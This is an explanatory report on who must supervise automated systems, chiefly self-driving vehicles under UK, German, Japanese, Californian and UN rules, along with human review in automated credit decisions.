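# Who must supervise automated systems: the allocation of human oversight duties in self-driving vehicles and automated lending

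## What does it mean to supervise an automated system, and who can be given the duty?

Human oversight is the work of watching an automated system, noticing when it goes wrong, and stopping, correcting or reviewing what it does. Legislators ask for it in many fields where machines now act or decide with little human help, including self-driving vehicles, where software steers, brakes and accelerates, and automated lending, where a statistical model largely determines who gets a loan. In both fields, the law usually still makes a person or firm responsible for oversight and for the result.

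More than forty government policies in the United States call for human oversight of algorithmic decisions, or for some human part in them, according to *Humans in the Loop*, a study by the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. But Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that proposals for oversight typically don't specify what it involves. They define it as a deliberate activity, for which an organisation has to choose people, train them and fit them into its structure. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

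### Oversight, control, accountability and liability

Oversight, control, accountability and liability tend to be confused with one another in this field. Oversight is a task. Control is the power to change the outcome. Accountability means having to explain an outcome to an authority or an affected person and face the consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. One party may have all four, as the driver of an ordinary car more or less does, but automation makes it easy to split them among different parties.

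Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. Crootof and colleagues recount sixteen known cases in which it switched itself off less than one second before a crash. The driver was assigned to supervise the system throughout, and in that last second also had sole control of the car, with no time left to use it. Tesla's engineers had decided when the system would hand over control. The federal safety regulator opened an investigation, and Tesla had to account to it for the design. When a robotic system causes an accident, American judges regularly hold the person nearest the machine liable.

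In lending, the division of responsibility is less visible. Suppose a credit bureau sells a bank a score for each applicant, and the bank's risk committee sets the lowest score it will accept. An underwriter, the employee who assesses loan applications, reviews the doubtful ones. The underwriter oversees the system, but the committee controls most outcomes because its threshold decides the applications that no underwriter reviews. If a refused applicant complains, the bank has to explain the refusal. If the refusal broke the law, the bank will probably pay, though the applicant's lawyers may also consider a claim against the credit bureau.

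Manheim and Homewood (2025) draw the lines differently in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Control covers operational measures taken before or while a system runs to prevent failures. Oversight covers governance and after-the-fact work that detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. A driver who brakes in time exercises control, while liability and an appeal against a refused loan both count as oversight. This scheme makes clear that watching prevents nothing unless somebody can also act. But it groups the person who watches with the party who is liable, and courts often have to decide whether they are the same party.

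Control also requires more than a way to intervene. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions from earlier research. The system must let the person intervene, and the person must have the information needed to judge its output, be free in practice to override it, and intend to do the job properly. An underwriter whose manager frowns on overrides has a way to intervene but isn't free in practice to use it.

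### In, on and outside the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe supervisors by their position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system run and can intervene. A person outside the loop reviews the system's decisions afterwards, usually many at once.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a more exact test than the loop metaphor, which is whether the system would still produce decisions if the person were removed. The person is in the loop if decisions would stop, and on the loop if they would continue. The test separates two arrangements that look nearly identical on a screen, one in which the software acts only if the person approves and another in which it acts unless the person objects within a set time. A distracted or overloaded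 supervisor halts the process in the first arrangement and lets everything through in the second.

Each position has drawbacks. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the firmest control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when volumes rise. Monitoring on the loop keeps the system fast but depends on alertness, which fades. Review from outside the loop can handle any volume, but the reviewer learns of harm to an individual late. Baum and Laux add that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than a clerk who must click "approve" every time. That is plausible, though it assumes the preparation actually happens.

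One person can hold several positions at once. A driver may have to confirm each lane change, which puts the driver in the loop for that task. The same car may pick its route by default and let the driver overrule it. Emergency braking happens too fast for a person to approve or veto, so the driver can at most adjust its settings beforehand, if the maker allows that.

Whether a person is in the loop also depends on how broadly the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which is fully automated if the task is moving the cabin but under human command if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, an underwriter who signs off a loan is in the loop of the loan decision but not of the score behind it. Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

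### What the driving levels ask of a person

The usual vocabulary for vehicles comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for transport engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system does all the driving, everywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for supervision because the human's job differs greatly between them.

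At level 2, the system both steers and controls speed, but the person is still the driver. The chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) reads: "You must constantly supervise these support features". The driver must watch the road and steer or brake when needed for safety, without waiting for a warning.

A level 3 vehicle has an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within defined conditions. The person may stop monitoring the road but must stay available to take over on request. British law calls a timed request of this kind a transition demand. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, from the American carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, warns that the driver may also have to take over after a mechanical failure, even if the system has made no request. If the person does not respond, the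 car may resort to a crude measure such as stopping in its lane.

At level 4 the system also handles its own failures and brings the vehicle to a safe state, though only within a limited area or set of conditions. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), summarizes this level as "System drives, you ride." The passenger has nothing to supervise, but someone else may. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the same standard under another number, describes a dispatching entity that checks each driverless vehicle's readiness before putting it into service.

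The scale is a voluntary standard and does not settle who is responsible for a crash. Two aspects of it cause trouble when people read it as law. First, a level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so a driver can go from level 3 to level 2, and from being on call to full supervision, within one journey. Second, the levels describe the role that the designers intended. SAE International explains that a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver.

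### The steps of a lending decision

Lending has no equivalent scale, and practice varies from lender to lender, but most automated decisions on consumer credit pass through the same steps.

The lender first gathers what the applicant declares about income, work and existing debts, and usually a credit bureau's record of past borrowing. A model then turns this data into a score that ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. Developers fit the model to the histories of earlier borrowers, so it bases the score on how people with similar records behaved. This judgement of whether someone will repay is called the creditworthiness assessment.

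The lender must set cut-offs before it can use the score to decide applications. A hypothetical lender might approve applicants who score 680 or more and refuse those below 620. Its managers chose those figures by weighing the profit on good loans against the losses on bad ones, and moving either figure by ten points would change the result for many people. Applications between 620 and 680 go to an underwriter, as do those with a warning sign, such as a declared income that does not match the bank statements. The underwriter can ask for documents, approve, refuse or offer a smaller loan. The lender then sends the applicant a notice of the outcome, which after a refusal may include reasons and a way to ask for a review.

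So a single lender uses all the positions around the loop. The underwriter is in the loop for the middle band. Outside that band, the software approves and refuses applications without anyone's consent, and analysts look at approval rates and defaults weeks or months later. A driver can check the car's behaviour against the road, but people who review credit scores often lack a natural baseline for an independent judgement, as the EDPS points out. An underwriter without one may defer to the score, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.

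### What the person is there to do

Even a precisely defined position does not settle what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs that legislators may have in mind when they add a person to an automated process. The most obvious is correction, which includes fixing plain errors, countering bias and adapting a result to an unusual case. For example, an underwriter might approve a low-scoring applicant because her income dipped only during parental leave. A person may also provide resilience by taking over when the machine breaks down, or justify a decision by giving reasons for it. Some legislators want a human present out of respect for the dignity of the person affected, and others want somebody to hold accountable.

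The remaining roles on the list are less lofty. A person can deliberately slow a process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or link the software to its users. A person can also be a stand-in, there to show that something has been done. The three professors suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins.

Accountability can also fall on the wrong person. Earlier researchers coined "liability sponge" for a person who takes legal and moral blame without any real power over the outcome, and "moral crumple zone" for a person whose blame protects the technology and the firms behind it.

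These jobs have different requirements, so a rule that names none of them is hard to satisfy. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them but no power to alter them. A liability sponge needs only to be present. Crootof and colleagues imagine a law that puts an alert human at the wheel of an automated truck. If that person is there to correct the software, the maker has to design warnings and allow time to react, but if the aim is to protect drivers' jobs, any licensed driver will do. Similarly, under a rule that "a person must review every refused loan", a bank could appoint a clerk to read each file and explain the refusal. It would be unclear whether the bank had complied until someone settled whether the clerk needed the power to reverse the refusal.

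A person assigned to supervise an automated system may still do it badly. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and start seizing their wages and tax refunds without human review. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the accusations were still wrong. The two figures cover different cases, so the difference between them is only a rough measure of how much the reviewers helped.

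### Who can hold the duty, and five questions to ask

An oversight duty is a legal requirement to carry out human oversight or to provide for it. Legislators can give this duty to several parties. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market, like a carmaker or a firm that sells credit scores. The deployer uses it in its business, like a robotaxi operator or a bank. The individual supervisor is the driver, remote operator or underwriter. A public authority can approve systems, collect crash reports or inspect a lender's files. The affected person normally has rights rather than duties, but if a refusal is reviewed only when the applicant asks, the applicant in effect has to notice any errors.

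Several of these parties can share the work. Gaube and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an operator monitors individual outputs, an expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer watches how the others communicate. They insist that each needs an explicit task.

Five questions bring out what a given duty amounts to. For a level 3 driver, and for an underwriter with a referred application, typical answers would be these:

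| Question | Level 3 driver | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the duty? | The person in the driver's seat | The lender, which assigns an employee |
| What is the task? | Take over the driving on request | Judge an application that the score did not settle |
| When? | Within seconds | Before the lender notifies the applicant |
| With what power? | Steering wheel and pedals | Approve, refuse or ask for documents, within the lender's policy |
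| What follows from failure? | Possibly a penalty or a claim for damages | Possibly a complaint or penalty against the lender, or discipline at work |

The fourth question is the easiest to skip when drafting a rule. A rule can name a supervisor, describe the task and set a penalty, yet give the supervisor no workable way to change the result. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm that they cannot prevent, and from the outside it looks like human control.

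## What must the person inside an automated car do?

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car must supervise constantly while a level 2 system is running, but need only be ready to take over while a level 3 system is running. In tests and early robotaxi services, a company may also employ someone to sit in the car and watch it drive.

### The driver of an assisted car

The main international rules for level 2 systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where many countries agree on technical standards for vehicles. UNECE calls these systems "driver control assistance systems". The regulation binds carmakers, who need approval for a vehicle type before they can sell it. UNECE did not intend it to impose duties on drivers. Drivers' duties come from each country's traffic law, which treats the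 person as the driver of an ordinary car.

UNECE accepts that an assistance system will meet conditions it cannot recognise and may not be able to obey every country's traffic rules, and it expects the driver to make up for both. It also predicts that drivers will supervise less as the system improves, because they will come to trust it and may even mistake it for full automation. The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver.

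The system can start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car is able to monitor the driver. It then checks whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and, mainly by following the driver's gaze, whether the eyes are on the road. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. If a driver travelling faster than 10 km/h looks away and does not look back, the original version of the regulation sets these latest times for the car's response:

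| Seconds after the driver looks away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ask the driver to look at the road | 140 m |
| 8 | Repeat the request more insistently, with a sound or vibration | 220 m |
| 13 | Tell the driver to take over the steering at once | 360 m |
| 18 | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 500 m |

A manufacturer may warn sooner or skip stages. A separate sequence starts when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, or up to ten if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the car begins such a stop more than once in a trip, the driver cannot switch the system back on until the car is restarted.

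These limits allow a good deal of inattention. At 100 km/h, a car can travel 140 metres before the first warning, far enough to reach the back of a traffic jam. The monitoring also detects only physical signs. UNECE concedes that the monitoring cannot directly assess whether the driver is thinking about the road, so a driver who stares ahead while thinking about work will pass.

UNECE's member countries have since loosened the rules on keeping hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarizes a first set of amendments, which allowed systems to stop asking drivers to hold the wheel and to start manoeuvres themselves. These amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, according to the United Nations (2025). A second set extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than highways and tightens driver monitoring. The UN forum adopted it in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs'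 *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

The second set met some resistance. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but feared that the other changes would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments had added new uses and was not meant to repair safety defects. This did not answer China's question, and the chair invited all delegations to send safety data.

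The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), an advanced driver-assistance system, for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel if they can put them back immediately, but they must keep their eyes on the road and may not, for example, read a newspaper. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

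RDW bases its case for the system's safety largely on this monitoring. It first called the system safer than other driver assistance systems. After a parliamentary debate in June 2026, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* said only that it was "at least as safe". By then, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, and RDW reported no relevant incidents. This gives some reassurance about frequent minor failures but little evidence about fatal crashes, because western European roads have only a few deaths per billion kilometres driven. RDW now requires monthly rather than yearly safety reports.

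In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects to hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads. The EU has not yet decided whether to approve Tesla's system across the whole bloc. According to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the meeting to discuss approval is now set for 15 December 2026. The system is now called "Tesla Assisted Driving", according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

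### The user-in-charge

British law calls the person in a level 3 car the user-in-charge and defines the role in section 46 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The role applies only when the government has authorised the vehicle to drive itself with a level 3 feature and that feature is on. The person must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. When the feature is off, the same person is an ordinary driver.

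According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the user-in-charge does not have to watch the road and may use the car's built-in screen for other things, because the screen will switch off when the person must take over driving. Using a mobile phone remains illegal. The person must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a valid licence, and keep within the limits for alcohol and drugs. The department has asked whether users-in-charge should need special training.

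Most of these duties still apply because section 49 of the Act treats the user-in-charge as the driver. Section 47 then removes the user-in-charge's criminal liability for how the vehicle drives, so they commit no offence if it runs a red light or fails to signal. The regulator can instead take action against the authorised self-driving entity, the firm responsible for how the car drives.

The immunity also covers some consequences that appear only after the car has handed back control. Suppose the car enters a junction much too fast and the person takes over just before it hits another vehicle. The person is not guilty of a criminal offence caused by the car's earlier driving unless their own driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence.

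Section 48 sets out the exceptions. The immunity ends once the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences if the person chooses to get out and leave the car where it stopped. A person also loses it by deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself in places or conditions outside its authorisation, or by knowingly using a car that someone else has tampered with in this way.

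A user-in-charge may stop watching the road but must still consider the car's condition before engaging the system. The Act makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a careful user when the system was switched on. A badly worn tyre might qualify. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle's dangerous state causes a death.

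Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the person was the user-in-charge at the time and that the period for taking over had not ended. Much of the evidence will presumably be in the car's records, which the defendant may not have. The government can require firms to collect and share this data, but the immunity will be less useful to a defendant who cannot get the data quickly.

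These rules still depend on a statement of safety principles, which must take effect before ministers can authorise any vehicle under the Act. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the consultation on a draft was to run until 9 September 2026.

### Ten seconds to take over

The hardest moment for a user-in-charge is the transition demand, when the system signals them to take back control. The best-known time limit for responding is the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems. The Department for Transport calls this minimum a de facto international benchmark.

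Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h and approaches roadworks that its system cannot handle. It gives a visible and audible warning and stops any film playing on the built-in screen. The person inside has at least ten seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take control. The car covers about 280 metres in that time and must keep driving safely. A person who takes the wheel after seven seconds is the driver from then on. If nobody responds in time, the car must bring itself to a safe stop, which is called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

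Under the Act, the car must give a further alert when this period ends. The person then loses their immunity, even if they have not touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. A person who misses the demand would therefore be protected if the car swerved into another lane in breach of its safety requirements. But if the car stopped as it was supposed to and blocked the road, the person might have to answer for the obstruction.

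If a police officer directs the car to stop, the car may also issue a transition demand and pass on the order. The person must obey the order once they take control or the time allowed for doing so runs out, whichever comes first.

The Act requires ministers to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that the transition period is long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it does not fix a length. The Department for Transport has asked whether later rules should set a minimum length. The demand must be perceptible to anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, so a sound alone would not be enough for a deaf driver.

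The new UN rules on automated driving systems also move away from a single fixed period. In the draft that the department describes, the maker chooses the period and justifies it in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the adoption of the rules in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), they are now UN Regulation 185, and before the final vote negotiators changed the requirements for handing over control or stopping.

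A fixed minimum takeover time is easy to test, and drivers can learn what to expect from any car. But ten seconds may be too little for someone who has turned round to help a child in the back seat, even if it is ample on an empty motorway. A safety case can account for such differences, but it relies more on the maker's evidence about human behaviour and on the authority's ability to judge that evidence. Experiments on takeover time can inform that judgement. If makers choose different periods, someone who hires an unfamiliar car may also misjudge how long they have to respond.

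### The German duty to remain ready

German law gives the person in a level 3 car a somewhat broader duty. Under section 1b of the Road Traffic Act, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over. Drivers must take back control without undue delay when the system prompts them to, or when they recognise, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer exist.

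Under this second trigger, a German driver may have to act without any request or alert from the car, for example if a tyre bursts or heavy snow begins to cover the road. In Britain, the user-in-charge's immunity for the car's driving depends on whether the time to respond to a transition demand has ended. The user may still choose to intervene, but does not lose the immunity merely by failing to notice that the system cannot handle the conditions.

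The German rule uses the person's ability to hear a bang or feel the car shake, which gives some protection when the system fails to detect that it has reached its limits. But it is hard to know in advance what counts as obvious to someone who may lawfully be reading, and a court will judge that after a crash, when the warning signs are easier to see. The British rule gives the person more certainty and leaves more of the risk with the firm behind the system.

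### The employed safety driver

Companies that develop self-driving cars usually begin with a safety driver behind the wheel. Even in a level 4 prototype, the safety driver's task resembles that of a level 2 driver, because nobody yet knows whether the system can drive safely without supervision. The safety driver watches the road and the car and intervenes before a mistake becomes dangerous.

British law distinguishes a safety driver from a user-in-charge. Under section 1 of the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, but a safety driver does monitor for that purpose. If the government has not authorised the test car, the person inside cannot be a user-in-charge and has no immunity under section 47. The ordinary duties of a driver are the natural starting point for deciding what that person must do.

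The safety driver also keeps the journey legal. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised system is driving and a licensed operator oversees the trip. Where the safety driver sits therefore matters. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put employees in the front passenger seat. An employee there who can only press a stop button may be able to end a journey but not steer round an obstacle. It is open to argument whether that employee would be "in position to exercise control" in the British sense.

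Britain's permit scheme for automated passenger services allows passengers to ride in vehicles still on trial as well as in finished ones. Simmons & Simmons date the scheme's start to May 2026. A vehicle may carry paying passengers and still need a safety driver, and the company must then keep that driver attentive through what may be a long and uneventful shift.

Unlike a private motorist, a safety driver works under conditions that an employer sets. The company chooses the route, the software and the length of the shift, and decides how to train drivers and check that they are watching. It therefore controls much of what makes good supervision possible, but the driver may still be prosecuted, as happened after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

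### Keeping assistance and self-driving apart

The person in the seat may find it hard to tell level 2 from level 3, since both cars may steer, brake and change lanes hands-free. A level 2 car will warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, while a level 3 car lets the person watch a whole film. If the car hits someone, the level 2 driver may have committed an offence by failing to watch the road, whereas the level 3 user-in-charge would normally be immune. A driver who mistakes a level 2 system for a level 3 one leaves the car without a competent supervisor.

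The British government is trying to prevent that mistake by restricting the words sellers use. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes the aim as reducing the risk that drivers misunderstand or over-rely on automated features. From 7 January 2027, businesses may use eight terms to promote a vehicle to users only if it is officially recognised as self-driving. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) list the terms as "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving".

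The ban concerns the vehicle as a whole. Simmons & Simmons explain that a carmaker may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking" if it does not suggest that the car drives itself. A broader offence in section 79 of the Act covers any business communication likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can safely drive itself, even if the communication uses none of the eight terms. Both offences carry up to two years in prison, and managers can be guilty if they consented to the offence or caused it by neglect. As of July 2026, ministers had not yet brought this part of the Act into force.

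Clearer names should help buyers who have never used such a system. They will probably help an owner less if the car has driven without trouble for months, because that owner has learned from experience to trust it, as UNECE feared. The offences also apply only to people acting in the course of business, so a private owner can post a video calling an assisted car "self-driving" without breaking these rules, even though it may mislead as many people as an advertisement would.

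## Who must supervise a vehicle that has no driver?

Besides steering, a driver has to notice and deal with events such as a tyre bursting, a passenger fainting or a police officer waving the traffic back. A level 4 vehicle may carry nobody able to do this, so lawmakers must assign these tasks to someone outside the vehicle and decide who is responsible for the driving itself. Britain plans to divide the work between two firms. Germany and Japan also require a human supervisor, and California places most duties on the manufacturer and sets standards for its remote staff.

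### Britain's two firms

In Britain, every vehicle authorised to drive itself must have an authorised self-driving entity. Under section 6 of the Automated Vehicles Act, this firm must ensure that the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally throughout its life. The Department for Transport wants the firm to have enough money to update the software throughout that period and to pay any penalties.

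A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge will also need a licensed operator. Section 12 of the UK Parliament's Act gives the operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems" during the journey. The department's examples include maintenance faults, passengers in difficulty, badly loaded goods and situations that the driving system cannot handle. The operator might detect these problems by tracking each vehicle's location, route, occupants and load. It might respond by talking to passengers, sending out a support vehicle, advising the driving system or, to a limited extent, driving the vehicle remotely.

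The operator is responsible for the whole journey, even if the vehicle drives itself for only part of it. If a remote driver takes a lorry from a depot to the motorway, where the automated system takes over, the operator oversees both parts.

The department distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person might identify an object or suggest a path. Assistance should not be safety-critical, and the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This can be hard to apply in practice. An assistant who tells a car that it may cross the centre line to pass a broken-down van is only giving advice, but if the advice is bad, the car could move towards oncoming traffic unless the system detects the danger. The entity would presumably be responsible for a system that followed dangerous advice, and the operator for the assistant who gave it.

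One company may hold both roles, and the government intends to design the two schemes to fit together. If different companies hold them, the companies may dispute what caused a failure. For example, a car might stop at a junction because its software misread a sign, then block the road for twenty minutes because no assistant answered. Private ownership would complicate matters further, because the operator might only manage breakdowns, leaving the owner to arrange insurance and keep the car roadworthy.

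Much of the operator's duty is still undecided. In a call for evidence that closed on 5 March 2026, the department asked what should determine how many vehicles one remote assistant may support at a time. It also asked whether to regulate the working hours and conditions of remote assistants and drivers, and whether to restrict outsourcing. An operator that outsources its control room would keep ultimate legal responsibility, but the people best placed to notice a problem would work for a company that may not hold a licence that could be withdrawn.

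The government's June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), largely confines the draft statement of safety principles to the vehicle's behaviour, such as how well it anticipates hazards and obeys traffic rules. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted the statement to cover third-party suppliers, but the 2026 consultation leaves many of the suggestions that go beyond the vehicle's behaviour to later parts of the framework. The government had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation. Section 12 only empowers ministers to set up operator licensing, so the operator's detailed duties will depend on regulations.

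The penalties are clearer. The regulator will be able to fine either firm, order it to comply or provide redress, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation or licence. Firms that mislead the regulator about safety or ignore a statutory notice may also be prosecuted.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, provided that a human acts as technical supervisor. Section 1d of the Road Traffic Act defines the technical supervisor as the person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle's autonomous driving function.

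Sections 1e and 1f set out how a supervisor approves a manoeuvre. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the vehicle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The vehicle may not cross the line on its own. It must first bring itself to a safe state, then propose a way to continue and send the supervisor enough data to judge the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if the data is good enough and the manoeuvre would put nobody at risk. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out.

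Human and machine therefore check each other. Under Baum and Laux's test, the supervisor is in the loop for this manoeuvre because the vehicle will not cross the line without approval. For the rest of the journey, the supervisor need not watch the road continuously, but must respond when the vehicle signals that it needs to be deactivated, assess its reports about its own condition, and contact the passengers if it has stopped for safety. This arrangement depends heavily on the vehicle detecting when it needs help, because a supervisor who receives no signal may have no reason to check on it.

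The ordinance that put these rules into practice in 2022 required supervisors to have a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, training by the manufacturer and a suitable driving licence. An engineer may be better at interpreting a sensor fault, but judging whether a car can safely pass a van is closer to ordinary driving, and the rule would exclude an experienced bus driver without a technical background.

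The vehicle's keeper and manufacturer also have duties. The keeper, usually the firm that runs the vehicle, must maintain it and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's tasks. The manufacturer must assess the vehicle's risks, protect its electronics and radio link from attack, and offer training to the people who operate it.

Remote driving falls under a separate German ordinance, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial. A remote driver steers the vehicle in real time from a control station and is legally its driver. A technical supervisor who approves a manoeuvre is not legally the driver, because the vehicle still carries it out. A company that wants its staff to do both jobs must follow both sets of rules.

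### Japan's appointed supervisor

Japan has allowed level 4 services on its roads since April 2023. To run one, a company must obtain a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, and appoint a supervisor for what the law calls "specified automated operation". The supervisor rides in the vehicle or monitors it from elsewhere, checks that the automated system is working properly, and must end the automated operation if it is not.

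The supervisor also takes over some of a driver's duties after a crash, including alerting the emergency services, reporting to the police and sending staff to the scene. The German rules focus on helping the vehicle continue its journey, whereas the Japanese rules give more attention to what happens after it stops. The commission can suspend or revoke the company's permit, so the company has a strong reason to choose and equip its supervisors well.

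### California's manufacturer and its remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They place most duties on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that fits its own driving technology to another firm's cars. A robotaxi company may therefore be the manufacturer, the operator and the employer of the remote staff. In that case, the authorities can pursue the same company whichever part of the service fails.

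California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines two remote jobs. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. A remote assistant gives advice or information when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may also give the vehicle a revised goal or alert it that it needs to stop safely, but does not drive. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the agency aligned both definitions with the SAE standard after companies complained that its draft requirements did not match industry practice.

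Both jobs require a driving licence. The California State Assembly's briefing for legislators, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), adds that remote drivers must have held theirs for three years, have no penalty points for negligent driving and be licensed for the type of vehicle they drive. The company must immediately remove anyone who no longer qualifies. The DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign licences, so remote staff may work outside the United States.

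Limits on working time are less consistent. The remote driver of a heavy goods vehicle may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for remote drivers of lighter vehicles. A Californian taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. A remote robotaxi driver therefore has less protection against fatigue than an ordinary taxi driver. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same standards for remote staff to vehicles in commercial service.

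A manufacturer must describe its remote operations in its safety case before it can test without a driver. It must explain what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see and how it trains them. It must also report the average and longest delays on the communication link and show that it accounted for them when testing the system. These disclosures help the DMV spot weaknesses in remote operations, though the manufacturer proposes its own response times for ordinary requests.

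The state itself sets the time limits for emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, one caller to Waymo waited 53 minutes. The person who answers must know what is happening around the vehicle, so a general call centre would not meet this requirement. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If officials close off an area during an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

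A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the car's behaviour could have injured someone. According to the Assembly's briefing, the notice carries no fixed penalty and it is unclear how the DMV will respond. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on the company to report its own alleged offences.

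The DMV can now also put pressure on a manufacturer by reducing its fleet, hours or area of operation, or by requiring someone to be in the vehicle under certain conditions. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which made it reluctant to act on lesser failures. A company whose remote staff repeatedly answered late could now lose part of its business without having to shut down.

### What the UN rules ask of makers

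According to UN News, the UN rules of 24 June 2026 on automated driving systems require makers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. A maker must run an audited safety management system throughout the driving system's life and prove that its simulations and other tests are credible. It must also monitor and report on the vehicles' performance once they are on the road. The vehicles must record safety-relevant data so investigators can check the maker's account of what happened.

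These rules are not yet binding as a UN Regulation. The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect when it ends, in early 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries that do not use the UN approval system, including the United States and China. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal for it contained similar requirements for safety management, testing and monitoring.

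The UN working group left remote assistance out of the first version of its regulation and listed it as future work, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, counted 19 references to remote functions in the draft regulation, which defined only one of these functions, "remote termination". WMG asked for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, according to a document listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

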